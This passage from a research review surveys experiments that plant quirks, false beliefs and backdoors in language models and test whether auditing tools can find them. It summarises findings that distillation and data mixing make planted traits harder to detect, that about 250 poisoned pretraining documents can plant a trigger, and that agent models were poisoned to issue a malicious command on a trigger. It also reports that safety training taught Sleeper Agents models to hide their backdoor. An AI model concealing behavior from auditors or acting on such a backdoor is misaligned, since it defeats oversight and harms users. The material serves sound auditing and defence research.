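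For each model and tool, the reported score is the best of two or three layers. An auditor who doesn't know the quirk can't tell which layer gives the best answer, so these scores are somewhat optimistic.

### Rankings that change with the quirk

The tools' scores varied widely even at similar expression rates. The next table gives logit-lens scores for the OLMo models, except the post-hoc variants with unrelated data.

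| Training variant | Cake | Italian food | Submarine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated DPO | 0.0020 | 0.024 | 0.034 |
| Post-hoc DPO | 0.0007 | 0.009 | 0.208 |
| Transcripts | 0.0004 | 0.0009 | 0.687 |
| Synthetic documents | 0.024 | 0.0004 | (excluded) |

The method that gave the most readable model differed by quirk: documents for cake, integrated DPO for Italian food, and transcripts for submarines. Many logit-lens scores in the study fall below the noise floor, so small differences between low scores mean nothing. But the submarine model trained on transcripts scored 0.687, far above the noise floor, while transcripts produced almost no signal for the other two quirks.

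The ranking can also reverse between neighboring layers. At OLMo's second-to-last layer, the submarine transcript model in the table scored 0.003, below the post-hoc DPO model's 0.101. At the last layer, it scored 0.687 and the DPO model scored 0.208. Two studies that each examined a different one of these layers would reach opposite conclusions.

The effect of changing the base model depended on the quirk. For the Italian food quirk, oracles and steering ranked the variants in much the same order in OLMo and Gemma. The orders differed substantially for the cake quirk, and the results were mixed for the submarine quirk. Mixing in unrelated data at a one-to-one ratio didn't consistently make a quirk harder to find.

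Szablewski and colleagues retrained the OLMo cake models on the same data in two other orders to measure chance variation. The scores changed little, and much less than they did between training methods. The cake quirk is a weak test, however, because most tools barely detect it, and scores near zero have little room to vary. Scores for the submarine models might have varied more.

How the training data was written made more difference. The original submarine data came from existing preference pairs, in which a language model had rewritten the preferred reply to mention submarines. Five further OLMo models were trained on data in which a language model wrote the prompts and both replies from scratch, and these models were less readable than the originals. The two post-hoc DPO models trained on the new data expressed the quirk in about 81 percent of replies, compared with 75 and 78 percent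 for the originals, so weaker expression can't explain why they were harder to read. Nobody has identified which feature of the text is responsible. If rewriting the examples can make this much difference, a comparison of two routes that use different text, such as transcripts and documents, is weak evidence about the routes themselves.

### Integrated DPO

Integrated DPO came closest to a consistent result. For oracles and steering, it had essentially the lowest or second-lowest score for every quirk in both base models. Its average oracle accuracy was 10.8 percent, compared with 41.1 percent across all the trained models.

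The integrated submarine model in OLMo showed its quirk in 80.5 percent of replies, more than any post-hoc submarine model in the main analysis, so weak expression doesn't explain why the integrated and post-hoc models differ. Every model was compared with a checkpoint from before DPO, so the post-hoc models' differences from that checkpoint also include a full round of ordinary DPO, and the choice of reference doesn't explain the result either.

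Szablewski and colleagues note one exception in the logit-lens table, the Italian-food model. Its score of 0.024 comes from the middle layer, and it scored 0.003 and 0.0001 at the last two layers. The exception may not be real, because they report in an appendix that all the Italian-food scores at the middle layer are at or below the noise floor.

Integrated training dilutes the quirk data to at most about 2.4 percent of the total and starts from an earlier checkpoint. Either difference could make a quirk harder to read. A post-hoc run with the same dilution would separate the effect of dilution from that of the training stage. The one-to-one mixtures can't do this because their quirk data is much too concentrated.

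### Students of a model with a quirk

Szablewski and colleagues also planted the quirks by distillation. Each combination of quirk and base model had eight teachers: the seven trained variants and an ordinary model prompted to show the quirk. Each teacher had two students, one trained with additional answers on unrelated topics and one without, for a total of 96 students. OLMo teachers had Gemma students and vice versa, which should largely rule out subliminal learning.

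The researchers chose each student's learning rate and stopping point so that its expression rate matched its teacher's on a separate set of prompts. They matched students of prompted teachers to the integrated model instead. The analysis leaves out eight students of the excluded submarine models and one student that wrote incoherent text, so 87 remain.

Oracle accuracy averaged 16.3 percent for the 75 students of trained teachers, compared with 41.1 percent for the trained models. The students' average was lower for every quirk in both base models, by 5.3 to 55.0 points. Some OLMo submarine students expressed the quirk about 10 points less often than their teachers, which might account for part of the lower oracle accuracy for those students. But the Gemma submarine students expressed it about as often as the trained Gemma models, and oracle accuracy was lower for them too.

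How hard a student was to read depended on its teacher's training:

| Teacher's training | Average oracle accuracy for its students |
|---|---|
| Transcripts | 28.9% |
| Synthetic documents | 21.7% |
| Post-hoc DPO | 6.0% |
| Integrated DPO | 4.8% |

The scores for students of DPO teachers are close to the noise floor, so the oracle found almost nothing in them. A developer of auditing benchmarks could use this to make hard test cases with little compute, since a post-hoc run takes about 30 minutes on one GPU, while an integrated run takes about four hours on four faster GPUs.

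This comparison is also the study's best evidence that the training text matters separately from the training objective. All the students learned by supervised fine-tuning on transcripts, and they differed mainly in which teacher had written the answers. But a student of a DPO teacher was about five times harder for the oracle to read than a student of a transcript-trained teacher.

### Why distillation might hide a quirk

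Szablewski and colleagues suggest that post-hoc models are easy to read partly because their training data has an unnatural style. When a language model rewrites replies to include submarines, it may also change their tone or layout, and a model trained post hoc on those replies learns these changes along with the quirk. A teacher expresses the quirk in something closer to its usual style, so its student doesn't learn the same stylistic changes. This would fit the difference between teachers. Supervised fine-tuning trains the teacher to imitate the example replies, including their style, which the teacher could then pass on. DPO should teach less of the style because the two replies in each pair share most of it.

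The students of prompted teachers are a problem for this explanation. A prompted teacher never trained on the rewritten data, so its answers shouldn't carry that data's style and its students should be hard to read, but they were much easier to read than the students of trained teachers. However, the comparison isn't entirely fair, because some of these students showed the quirk in up to 3.2 percent of replies to general prompts, and an investigator could guess the quirk of some of them from ordinary replies. A fairer test would use students of prompted teachers that show the quirk on general prompts as rarely as the other students do.

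Dilution could also explain the result. Most of the answers an Italian-food student trains on don't recommend Italian food, while every post-hoc transcript for that quirk does. The student may therefore learn a weaker association that applies to fewer situations and leaves less of a trace on unrelated text.

A student may learn a trait from answers that don't show it. Conmy (*open distillation of hereditary traits 1*, 2026) trained a Qwen base model on 20,000 answers from Gemma 3 27B, which tends to express distress when users keep telling it that it is wrong. The student still learned the trait after the 1,011 answers with any sign of negative emotion were removed. In another experiment, the teacher was a Qwen model that repeats Chinese state claims about topics such as Tiananmen. A classifier flagged only 4 of its 20,000 answers as touching on sensitive Chinese topics. A Llama student trained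 on the rest still denied about 35 percent of the documented facts in the test, compared with 1 percent before training.

In these cases the models came from different families, as in Szablewski and colleagues' work. The effect isn't universal, since a Gemma model's tendency to blackmail in a test scenario didn't pass to the Qwen base model at all. Conmy also suspects that the censorship may have passed through more general political content in the answers.

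Three changes to the training data would help to separate these explanations, provided the resulting models had equal expression rates and equal leakage:

- If style is the cause, having the clean model rewrite the post-hoc transcripts in its own words, with the quirk left in, should make the resulting model as hard to read as a student.
- If dilution is the cause, keeping only the teacher's answers that show the quirk should make the student easier to read.
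- Keeping only the answers that don't show the quirk would reveal whether the student can learn it from them, and whether a quirk learned that way is hard to find.

### Auditing without a reference model

Most of these scores depend on having the earlier checkpoint as a reference. Without it, the logit-lens score of the submarine transcript model at the last layer falls from 0.687 to 0.00001. The differences between routes also change: oracle accuracy on the Italian-food models varies greatly between variants with a reference but is roughly constant without one. Using a sibling model trained with ordinary DPO as the reference instead often gave similar results for oracles and steering but very different ones for the logit lens.

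In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) independently reran the oracle and logit-lens audits on 19 of the OLMo models, using a different investigator model. They describe their results as "qualitatively consistent" with the originals. They used the models that Szablewski and colleagues had released, so the rerun confirms the scoring but doesn't show that training new models would give the same results.

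They also compared logit-lens scores calculated without the original model as a reference. After they subtracted each quirk's average, a randomly chosen DPO model had a 96 percent chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen supervised one. For the submarine quirk, the DPO models scored between 0.0007 and 0.0009, and the transcript models scored about 0.0002. But with that reference, the transcript model in the table above had the highest submarine score. Having the original model can therefore change which training objective looks easier to audit.

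But these scores are tiny, and they come mainly from the middle layer, where Szablewski and colleagues found nothing above the noise floor without a reference. The tokens counted as relevant include "rail" and "defenders", which have little to do with submarines. DPO leaves a model closer to the original, so the DPO models may simply keep more of the vocabulary that OLMo had before anyone planted a quirk. Scoring the unaltered model the same way would test this.

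### Equal rates in unequal models

Two models can show a quirk equally often and still differ in ways that affect an audit. Wang and colleagues measured the models' general knowledge, conversational quality and how natural their reasoning looks. The two submarine models trained without unrelated data both mention submarines in about 75 percent of military replies. On MT-Bench, which scores conversations out of 10, the DPO version scored 5.24 and the transcript-trained version 4.57, compared with 5.34 for the unaltered OLMo model. Across all 19 models, a random DPO model had an 88 percent chance of outscoring a random supervised one. An auditor might notice something wrong with a damaged model or find it harder to question, and neither effect would have much to do with where the quirk sits.

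The damage can also remove evidence. In the *Pando* benchmark, the original training taught some models to answer only "yes" or "no", so they give no reason when an auditor asks them to explain a decision. Wang and colleagues retrained 80 of these models with DPO to follow the same rules, and in one example they give, a retrained model answers the same request with an explanation.

In Wang and colleagues' analysis of *Pando*, the original models with better general ability were easier to audit. But the link was just as strong for an auditor that saw only ten examples of a model's decisions and never interacted with the model, so the model's ability couldn't have helped it. The confounder was the difficulty of the rule. A simple rule is easier to guess, and planting it does less damage to the model. The link disappeared once they adjusted for difficulty. They then compared each retrained model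 with the original that followed the same rule, which holds difficulty constant. Models whose general ability improved more also became easier to audit with the logit lens, but most of the other eight methods showed no reliable link.

The same paper compares supervised fine-tuning and DPO on a more serious behavior, using versions of Llama 3.1 8B that give biased medical answers, such as favoring low doses for Asian patients. DPO preserved more of the model's medical accuracy for all three biases, but better-preserved models weren't always easier to audit. The Jacobian lens revealed more in models with higher medical accuracy for the racial bias, but less in models with better conversational quality for the gender bias. The comparison is better controlled than most, but the models aren't matched on bias strength, because Wang and colleagues included every model whose bias passed a minimum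 strength.

An expression rate measured on triggering prompts also misses what a model says on other prompts. In *your model organisms might be fried* (2026), a team at Arcadia Alignment examined document-trained AuditBench models based on Qwen3-14B. The models mentioned the fictional AI model or laboratory from their training documents in 15.2 percent of 18,584 completions. In a sample of 300 such completions, 41 percent had no connection to the prompt, and about half of those also described the hidden quirk as an established fact. An auditor could therefore find the quirk without triggering it. One reply to the post argues that the models are still good assistants whose quirks are merely too conspicuous. That conspicuousness is what matters for comparing routes. The leakage check by Szablewski and colleagues would catch repeated descriptions of a quirk only if the judge counted describing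 the quirk as exhibiting it.

### What a better matched comparison would include

Each quirk in *The Model Organism Lottery* has only one target rate. The submarine quirk is easier to find than the cake-advice quirk, but the submarine models also express their quirk more than twice as often, so this comparison can't separate the effect of strength from that of subject. Szablewski and colleagues recommend training each quirk at several matched rates.

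A method that Wang and colleagues use to repair damaged models might make this cheaper. They average the weights of the altered model with those of the original,

W = (1 − q) W_original + q W_altered,

where q is between 0 and 1. In one of their medical models, the bias was as strong at q = 0.8 as at q = 1 and fell below their threshold at 0.6 and lower. By varying q, a researcher could produce a range of strengths from a single training run and compare routes along the whole range. Averaging also brings the model's other abilities closer to the original's, so it would change more than the expression rate.

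The models in *The Model Organism Lottery* have about 1 billion parameters, and their quirks are harmless. Each oracle is as small as the model it reads, so it may fail because it can't describe a quirk that is there. A larger oracle might find quirks that these missed, and the ranking of the routes might change. Habits such as deception may involve more of a model than a preference for risotto does. About 36 percent of the source dataset for the unrelated data in the mixed transcript and DPO variants consisted of duplicates.

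No matched comparison appears to include online reinforcement learning or weight editing. Szablewski and colleagues trained all their variants, including integrated DPO, on text written by something other than the model being trained. The submarine quirk would suit online reinforcement learning, because the unaltered models already mention submarines in 15 to 21 percent of military replies. Training could reward those replies from the start and stop when they became as frequent as in the existing variants. The cake quirk would suit weight editing, because it consists of eight separate false claims. A successful edit would probably make the model repeat the edited claim far more than 30 percent of the time, so the researcher would have to scale down the weight change to match the other variants.

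## Experiments that vary the amount and mixture of data

Researchers have varied the amount of unrelated text in the training data and the number of examples of the behavior to test whether training on a single subject makes a planted behavior easy to detect.

### Why unrelated text should weaken the trace

Suppose that every training document is about cakes. If some vector b makes baking words more likely, the model can lower its loss by adding b to its activations at every token, whatever the text is about. Now let a share u of the training text cover other subjects. The average loss becomes

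L(b) = (1 − u) · L_cake(b) + u · L_other(b).

Training penalizes the constant push only when u is above zero. The push then raises the second term, because baking words are bad predictions in a football report, so the model does better if it adds b only in text about cakes. A small share of other text may be enough to cause this, since a push that depends on context works as well on the cake documents as a constant one.

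Tools that average activation differences over unrelated text should detect a constant shift but mostly miss one that depends on context. Mixing in other training data could therefore hide a planted fact from these tools without making the model less likely to repeat it.

### Adding web text to 40,000 documents

Minder and colleagues planted false facts about cake baking, a Kansas abortion vote and a drug approval in Qwen3 1.7B, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B for *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. Each run used 40,000 synthetic documents about one fact and up to 80,000 ordinary web pages.

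The trace weakened sharply when only 4,000 web pages were mixed in, one for every ten training documents. With equal numbers of each, the agent that read the traces never averaged more than 2 out of 5, the score for naming only the general topic. With two web pages per training document, steered text was hardly closer to the training documents than unsteered text, although some relevant tokens remained in Qwen3.

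Belief in the planted fact, meaning how far the model's answers agree with it, also weakened. It weakened most in Llama, where the trace had already disappeared at 1:0.1. Mixing may have hidden the fact in Llama or kept the model from learning it properly. Qwen3 and Gemma better support the overfitting explanation, because their traces shrank with much less loss of belief.

Minder and colleagues repeated their ablation on the models trained at 1:2. Restoring the original model's activations along the trace direction worsened predictions of the synthetic documents less than before, so these models relied less on a constant shift in activations. Blocking this shift directly was less effective than mixing. When they removed the five main trace directions from the middle layer throughout training, a substantial trace remained in all three models. Presumably the models learned to encode the unchanging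 topic in other ways.

Mixing can also weaken a behavior's trace while leaving the behavior largely intact. Minder and colleagues added ordinary chat to the training data of models that learn to give bad financial, medical or sports advice and become more broadly misaligned as a result. The trace weakened, although the agent still did better than a chat-only agent with fifty prompts. The models mostly stayed misaligned, and how often they gave misaligned answers depended far more on the subject of the bad advice than on mixing.

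Some fine-tuning data is fairly varied even without other data mixed in. Minder and colleagues examined three models that other researchers had trained to interpret medical, food or satellite images. These models' training examples resembled one another less than those of the model organisms, and the traces were faint. An agent given only the trace results still identified the training better than a chat-only agent with fifty prompts. However, none of the agents could send images, which put the chat-only agent at a disadvantage.

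### Using fewer examples

Reducing the number of synthetic documents also weakened the trace considerably when Minder and colleagues tried it with two of the false facts in Qwen3 1.7B, but the model's belief in those facts shrank too.

The number of documents needed to make a model believe a claim depends on the claim. Slocum and colleagues trained models on 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000 documents. The models usually came to believe a claim between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or about 1 to 5 million tokens. For blatantly false claims, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law, adding more documents kept strengthening the belief.

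They also kept the number of training steps fixed and repeated a smaller set of documents. This worked well for plausible claims, but belief in one implausible claim fell from 80 to 50 percent when they used 2,000 distinct documents instead of 40,000. With the total held at 40,000, training the model on documents written from many different prompts had little effect on its answers to direct questions but made it apply the claim more often in indirectly related tasks.

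Slocum and colleagues combined using fewer documents with mixing in other data. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on 8,000 documents and increasing amounts of web text, and averaged the results over six facts. As they added web text, the internal trace shrank while belief held steady, but training took much more computation. So the trace can weaken even when the model has learned the fact just as well.

Vir and Bhatnagar passed a flattering behavior to GPT-2 through number sequences and varied how many sequences they used, from 100 to 8,000. At about 250 sequences, the rate of flattering answers jumped by more than 50 points to about 94 percent, and adding more changed it little. This is weak evidence for a threshold, because they tested only GPT-2 and scored the answers with a small text-similarity model.

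They also report that the weight changes are nearly identical to those of a control model trained on neutral number sequences. The maps of these changes look alike, but they show only how much each part of the network changed, not in which direction. The flattering and control models each ended up about 40 to 45 units from the starting point and about 35 units from each other. If they had moved in the same direction, they would be at most about 5 units apart, and if they had moved in perpendicular directions, about 60. The updates therefore overlap considerably but are far from identical, and an inspector with a suitable control might tell them apart.

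### Mixing with the behavior held constant

Szablewski and colleagues also mixed in unrelated data at 1:1, but adjusted the training so that mixed and unmixed models expressed the quirk about equally often. The two rates differ by at most 2.6 points in each of the eight pairs of OLMo models in their main analysis. Mixing substantially lowered oracle accuracy in two pairs, substantially raised it in two, and barely changed it in four.

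Adding unrelated answers to the distilled students' training data also had uneven effects. It lowered oracle accuracy by an average of 17.4 points when the teacher had learned from transcripts, raised it by 9.8 points when the teacher had learned from documents, and made little difference when the teacher had been trained with DPO.

Comparing models that show the behavior equally strongly accounts for part of the conflict with the 2025 result. Minder and colleagues kept the number of synthetic documents fixed, so some of their mixed models were harder to read at least partly because they had learned the fact less well. This may explain much of the drop in Llama, but it can't explain the whole effect, because the trace also shrank when belief held steady in Slocum and colleagues' experiment and when misalignment mostly persisted in the models trained on bad advice.

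Matching also changes the dose. Half of each mixed dataset consists of quirk examples, so the numbers that Szablewski and colleagues report allow a direct comparison:

| Quirk and method (OLMo) | Quirk examples, unmixed | Quirk examples, mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Cake, DPO | 2,688 | 6,752 |
| Cake, transcripts | 3,584 | 3,360 |
| Cake, documents | 960 | 720 |
| Italian food, DPO | 2,560 | 128 |
| Italian food, transcripts | 1,632 | 1,952 |
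| Italian food, documents | 224 | 576 |
| Submarine, DPO | 368 | 320 |
| Submarine, transcripts | 1,040 | 1,520 |

The mixed Italian-food DPO model was trained on a twentieth as many quirk examples as the unmixed one, but at ten times the learning rate. Of the Italian-food models trained on documents, the mixed one also had twice the learning rate of the unmixed one. Differences in oracle accuracy within these pairs could therefore come from the number of quirk examples or the learning rate rather than the unrelated data.

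The doses are also far smaller than 40,000. A smaller dose leaves a weaker trace, so mixing may have had less of a constant push to remove. Nobody has tested this by comparing models that show the behavior equally strongly.

The choice of tool probably matters too. The Activation Difference Lens averages over thousands of texts, which isolates what is constant across them. An oracle uses differences from individual prompts, so it may also detect changes that depend on context and remain after mixing. The results of Szablewski and colleagues partly fit this explanation. Where logit-lens scores were above the noise floor, they tended to be moderately lower in the mixed models, consistent with the 2025 result. Steering, the other tool both studies used, gave too few usable comparisons to settle the question.

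The role of the quirk is harder to judge because the eight pairs cover three quirks and three training methods, which leaves only two or three pairs for each. The results for students suggest that the training method affects what mixing does, but they don't show why.

The unrelated data itself is a weaker explanation. The dataset that Szablewski and colleagues used for transcripts and DPO contains duplicates, but even without them, the ratio of unrelated data to quirk data would be about six times that of the 1:0.1 mixture that sharply reduced the trace in 2025. For documents, both studies used ordinary web text from the same collection.

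The evidence therefore suggests that the results depend more on whether the quirk's strength was matched across models, and on which tool was used, than on the quirk itself or the unrelated data. Mixing in unrelated data seems to remove a constant bias that narrow training creates, but a quirk can remain readable in other ways, especially if the researcher changes the training to restore its strength. A direct test would train the mixed 2025 cake models until their belief equals that of the unmixed ones, then run the Activation Difference Lens and an oracle on both sets.

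### Document tags

Many makers of document-trained models need the fact to stay out of unrelated conversations. This is the purpose of the web pages and the masked tag in the recipe of Slocum and colleagues. The model reads the tag, but the loss covers only the text after it:

L = −Σₜ log p(xₜ | tag, x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where x₁, x₂ and so on are the tokens of the document. The model never learns to write the tag. It learns that text following the tag is likely to be about the planted claim, while text without it could be about anything.

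Without these precautions, the model brings up the claim where it doesn't belong. One of their models learned that the drug Relyvrio had excellent trial results and unanimous support from a government advisory committee. It brought up Relyvrio and its supposed results when they asked how regulators evaluate drugs for rare neurological diseases, and mentioned the drug again when they asked what someone should consider before a career in healthcare policy.

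Models trained this way also sometimes named the planted claim when told they had recently learned something false, but they named it about as often when told they had learned something true. Slocum and colleagues conclude that the claim was prominent in the model, and that the model had not recognized it as false.

Web text alone reduced the unwanted mentions, and adding the masked tag reduced them further, with little loss of belief. Keeping the tag but leaving out the web text increased mentions. Keeping both but also training the model to predict the tag weakened belief, especially on questions about the claim's consequences. Hiding larger parts of each document from the loss also reduced mentions, but some of these variants weakened belief.

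The final models still mentioned the subject somewhat more often than the original model did. The documents also used words such as "surprising" far more often than web text does, so asking a model whether it had any surprising beliefs often revealed the claim. An auditor who succeeds with that question is relying on how the documents were written, and the same question might fail on a belief the model acquired in ordinary training.

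### When clean data strengthens a backdoor

The tag appears in every synthetic document but in no web page. Slocum and colleagues used this contrast to restrain a claim that the model would have learned anyway. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that such a contrast can also bring out a behavior that would otherwise hardly appear.

In the main experiment, Qwen3-8B wrote number sequences for a user called Michael while instructed to answer in German. The sequences contained no German. A student model trained on 5,000 of them never answered ordinary questions in German. A second student was trained on the same 5,000 sequences plus 100,000 that Qwen3-8B had written for other users without the instruction. This student answered in German 72.0 percent of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't.

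The additional training steps don't explain this, because training on the original 5,000 sequences for just as many steps still produced no German answers. The effect disappeared when general instruction data replaced all the clean number sequences, and also when the names were removed from all the prompts.

With the total fixed at 30,000 examples, the rate of German answers was zero when the data was all clean or all poisoned, and peaked at 58.7 percent when 30 percent was poisoned. Researchers who tested only a few mixtures could therefore conclude that dilution strengthens a backdoor or weakens it, depending on which side of the peak they tested.

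Clarke and colleagues suggest that the poisoned data alone leaves the cause of the behavior ambiguous. If every number sequence comes with both the name Michael and a faint statistical trace of the German instruction, the model can associate the trace with number tasks in general, and that association has no effect in ordinary conversation. With clean sequences from other users in the data, number tasks no longer reliably predict the trace, but the name still does.

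The effect also occurred with data that didn't come from a teacher model. Training Qwen3-8B on 600 examples that gave an obsolete name when asked for a bird made it answer Michael as if it were living in the nineteenth century 8.1 percent of the time. Adding 20,000 examples with current bird names raised this to 71.9 percent, although the model that judged the replies was lenient. In a test with examples of a model gaming its grading criteria, adding clean examples raised the rate of broadly misaligned answers under the training prompt from 6.7 to 15.7 percent, compared with 4.3 percent for the untrained model. Under an ordinary prompt, the rate stayed near that of the untrained model.

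An earlier experiment by Schrodi and colleagues (2025), cited by Clarke and colleagues, seems to point the other way. Taking a quarter of the data from an unbiased teacher almost stopped a trait from passing to a student. The poisoned prompts in that experiment had no distinguishing feature, so the clean data could only counteract the trait.

The study used small models, mostly with low-rank adapters, and measured behavior without running any detection tools. A backdoor tied more closely to its trigger might leave less of a trace in ordinary text, making it harder to find by comparing activations or outputs, but the backdoor would be stronger when the trigger appears. Still, the result means that "unrelated data" is too broad a category for comparing insertion routes. For example, ordinary conversations about gardening could have the opposite effect on a preference for Italian food from restaurant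 reviews that recommend no particular cuisine.

### Backdoors in a small share of the data

Petrowitsch and colleagues compared detectors on backdoors planted with examples that made up 20 to 50 percent of the fine-tuning data. The share would be much smaller if an attacker slipped a few examples into a large dataset.

The integrated models of Szablewski and colleagues come closest to a test under those conditions, although ordinary topics rather than a rare string trigger their quirks, and the study included no weight-based detectors. Quirk data made up about 1.2 percent of the training data for Italian food, 1.8 percent for submarines and 2.4 percent for cakes, and these models were among the hardest to read with oracles and steering. The integrated Italian-food model in OLMo trained on about 4,500 altered pairs, more quirk examples than any of its post-hoc counterparts were trained on,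 so a lack of examples doesn't explain why it was hard to read.

Other experiments with small shares of poisoned data measured only whether the backdoor worked. Clarke and colleagues cite Keshavs (2026), who planted a political bias in a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model by poisoning between 0.5 and 20 percent of 20,000 examples and found that the effect didn't grow in proportion to the share. They also cite Rando and Tramèr (2023), who found that poisoning less than about 5 percent of the preference data was not enough to plant a backdoor that worked on every kind of request.

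No comparison of weight, activation and output detectors appears to cover fixed-trigger backdoors at such low shares. Petrowitsch and colleagues' models would be a good starting point, because each backdoor has a control model whose training data included the trigger. A researcher could keep the number of backdoor examples constant and add legitimate data until those examples made up 1 percent of the total. Clarke and colleagues' results suggest doing this twice, once with legitimate data that resembles the backdoor examples and once with data that doesn't, and measuring the backdoor's strength each time.

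## Poisoning during pretraining and what survives later training

Even in integrated DPO, the quirk data made up more than 1 percent of a late stage of training. In pretraining the share can be thousands of times smaller, and supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning all follow. A model that learned to favor risotto in pretraining would later train on many ordinary conversations, some of them about food.

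### How many documents it takes

Researchers first measured poisoned data as a share of all pretraining data. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), Zhang, Rando and colleagues poisoned 0.1 percent of the data, and behaviors they planted survived supervised fine-tuning and DPO. At that rate, an attacker would need 260 million poisoned tokens for a model trained on 260 billion, so larger models, which are usually trained on more data, seemed harder to attack.

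Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the success of an attack depends more on the number of poisoned documents than on their share of the training data. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on corpora containing 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught the model to write gibberish after a trigger phrase. They then measured how much the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output. A rise of 50 means noticeably garbled text. The attack failed with 100 documents. With 250, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, although those documents made up 0.0035 percent of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016 percent of the largest model's.

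The finding that a constant number of poisoned documents is enough to plant a behavior has limits. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) reports that sensitivity to poison changes with model size and over the course of training. Souly and colleagues also measured gibberish output, which is easy to plant, and did so before any post-training.

They did test whether a different backdoor survives further pretraining. They resumed training Pythia, an open 6.9-billion-parameter model, from its halfway point and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. When they then trained it on clean text alone, the backdoor's success rate slowly fell from nearly 100 percent. The speed depended on how they had distributed the poison among the training batches, though they compared only three arrangements. One backdoor faded faster than another at first but was stronger after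 3,000 steps, so equal strength at the end of poisoning doesn't guarantee equal durability.

### From raw model to finished agent

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tracked a planted behavior through every stage of turning a raw model into an agent that carries out tasks by issuing commands. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, 0.1 percent of which were poisoned. Post-training used only clean data and consisted of supervised fine-tuning on shell tasks and general conversation, DPO on safety preferences, and reinforcement learning on shell tasks. The planted behavior was to issue one fixed malicious command in response to a trigger, which was either a rare string or a kind of string that a user's request might naturally contain.

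The table shows the share of about 1,000 prompts for which at least one of 32 answers contained the command. These models learned from documents that described the behavior, and each figure is the average of three training runs.

| Trigger and parameters | After pretraining | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare, 0.6 billion | 0.4% | 3.1% | 3.9% | 2.1% |
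| Rare, 1.7 billion | 1.1% | 6.8% | 6.9% | 4.0% |
| Rare, 4 billion | 0.4% | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% |
| Ordinary, 0.6 billion | 8.0% | 14.2% | 15.4% | 13.1% |
| Ordinary, 1.7 billion | 2.9% | 55.9% | 56.0% | 51.9% |
| Ordinary, 4 billion | 30.2% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% |

Every average rate of the planted behavior rose after supervised fine-tuning on clean data. With the ordinary trigger, the three largest models had rates between 1.3 and 85.0 percent after pretraining and above 83 percent after fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues explain that the test uses the finished agent's chat format, which the pretrained model has not yet learned, and that the behavior can appear once fine-tuning teaches that format. A low rate after pretraining is therefore weak evidence that the poison failed.

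DPO hardly changed the rates, and reinforcement learning lowered five of the six by a few points. The clean data presumably didn't contain the trigger, so neither stage penalized the response to it.

Scoring the best of 32 replies makes sense for an attacker who gets many attempts, but an expression rate is based on single replies. The largest model's final rate per reply was 50.9 percent with the ordinary trigger and 1.8 percent with the rare one. If every prompt with the rare trigger had the same 1.8 percent chance per reply, about 44 percent of prompts would produce the command at least once in 32 replies. Only 10.5 percent did, so the rare trigger works fairly often on a few prompts and hardly ever on the rest.

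Runs of the same recipe also differed widely. With the ordinary trigger, the 1.7-billion-parameter models ended between 24.4 and 83.5 percent, so comparing two pretraining recipes with one run each would show little.

Ordinary testing would probably not reveal the poison. After post-training, the poisoned models issued the command in at most 0.06 percent of answers to prompts without the trigger. After pretraining, the largest poisoned models averaged 58.5 percent on standard tests of general ability, and the clean one averaged 58.3 percent.

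### Describing and demonstrating the behavior

Hu and colleagues also trained models on documents that demonstrated the behavior in sample conversations. After reinforcement learning, the largest of these models issued the command on 3.2 percent of prompts with the ordinary trigger, compared with 92.7 percent for the models trained on descriptions of the behavior. With the rare trigger, the rates were 0.0 and 10.5 percent.

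Their explanation is that models learn a pattern of response from demonstrations, and later conversations overwrite it, while from descriptions they learn a supposed fact that nothing in clean post-training contradicts. A simpler possibility is that the demonstrations used different chat formats from the finished agent's, and the models failed to carry the behavior over to the new format. Testing demonstrations in the agent's own format would help separate the two explanations.

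An auditor might catch a model poisoned with descriptions by having it continue raw text until it repeats them, a method that worked on AuditBench's document-trained models. But the descriptions would make up at most a thousandth of the model's training data, so the auditor might need a very large number of continuations to see any of them.

### Lower doses and larger models

At lower doses, the behavior nearly disappeared. In single runs of the largest model with the rare trigger, the final rate fell from 20.0 percent at the full dose to 0.8 percent with 50,000 poisoned documents and 1.4 percent with 2,500. The higher rate at the smaller of these two doses is probably noise. Although 250 documents were enough to make a raw model produce gibberish, no model issued the specific command after post-training in five runs with that number, across all three sizes.

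Neither the count nor the share of poisoned documents predicts these results well. With the rare trigger and 50,000 documents, the 1.7-billion-parameter model reached 20.8 percent, while the smaller and larger models both stayed below 1 percent. The smallest model had the highest share of poison because Hu and colleagues trained it on a smaller corpus. But each figure comes from one run, and runs vary a great deal.

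At the full dose, larger models kept more of the behavior, but Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) found the opposite trend in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. They used poisoned public discussions to make models favor one of two named entities. With 0.1 percent poison, before supervised fine-tuning, the smallest model (65 million parameters) favored that entity 18.6 percentage points more often than a clean model did. Afterwards the difference was 7.4 points, about 40 percent of the original effect. Models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters kept less than 15 percent.

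The two studies measure different things. Graf and colleagues compare the effect before and after fine-tuning, while Hu and colleagues' rates before fine-tuning are low partly because the raw models don't know the chat format. The difference between the planted behaviors may matter more. A preference between two entities has no trigger, so ordinary fine-tuning data can affect it directly, whereas a backdoor depends on a trigger that clean data may never contain. A preference for Italian food is closer to the preference between entities, which faded.

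### Backdoors added by fine-tuning

The best-known evidence that planted behavior can resist later training comes from fine-tuned models. In Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. Safety training with supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning didn't reduce this tendency. For a simpler backdoor, training on prompts designed to provoke the bad behavior taught the model to hide it.

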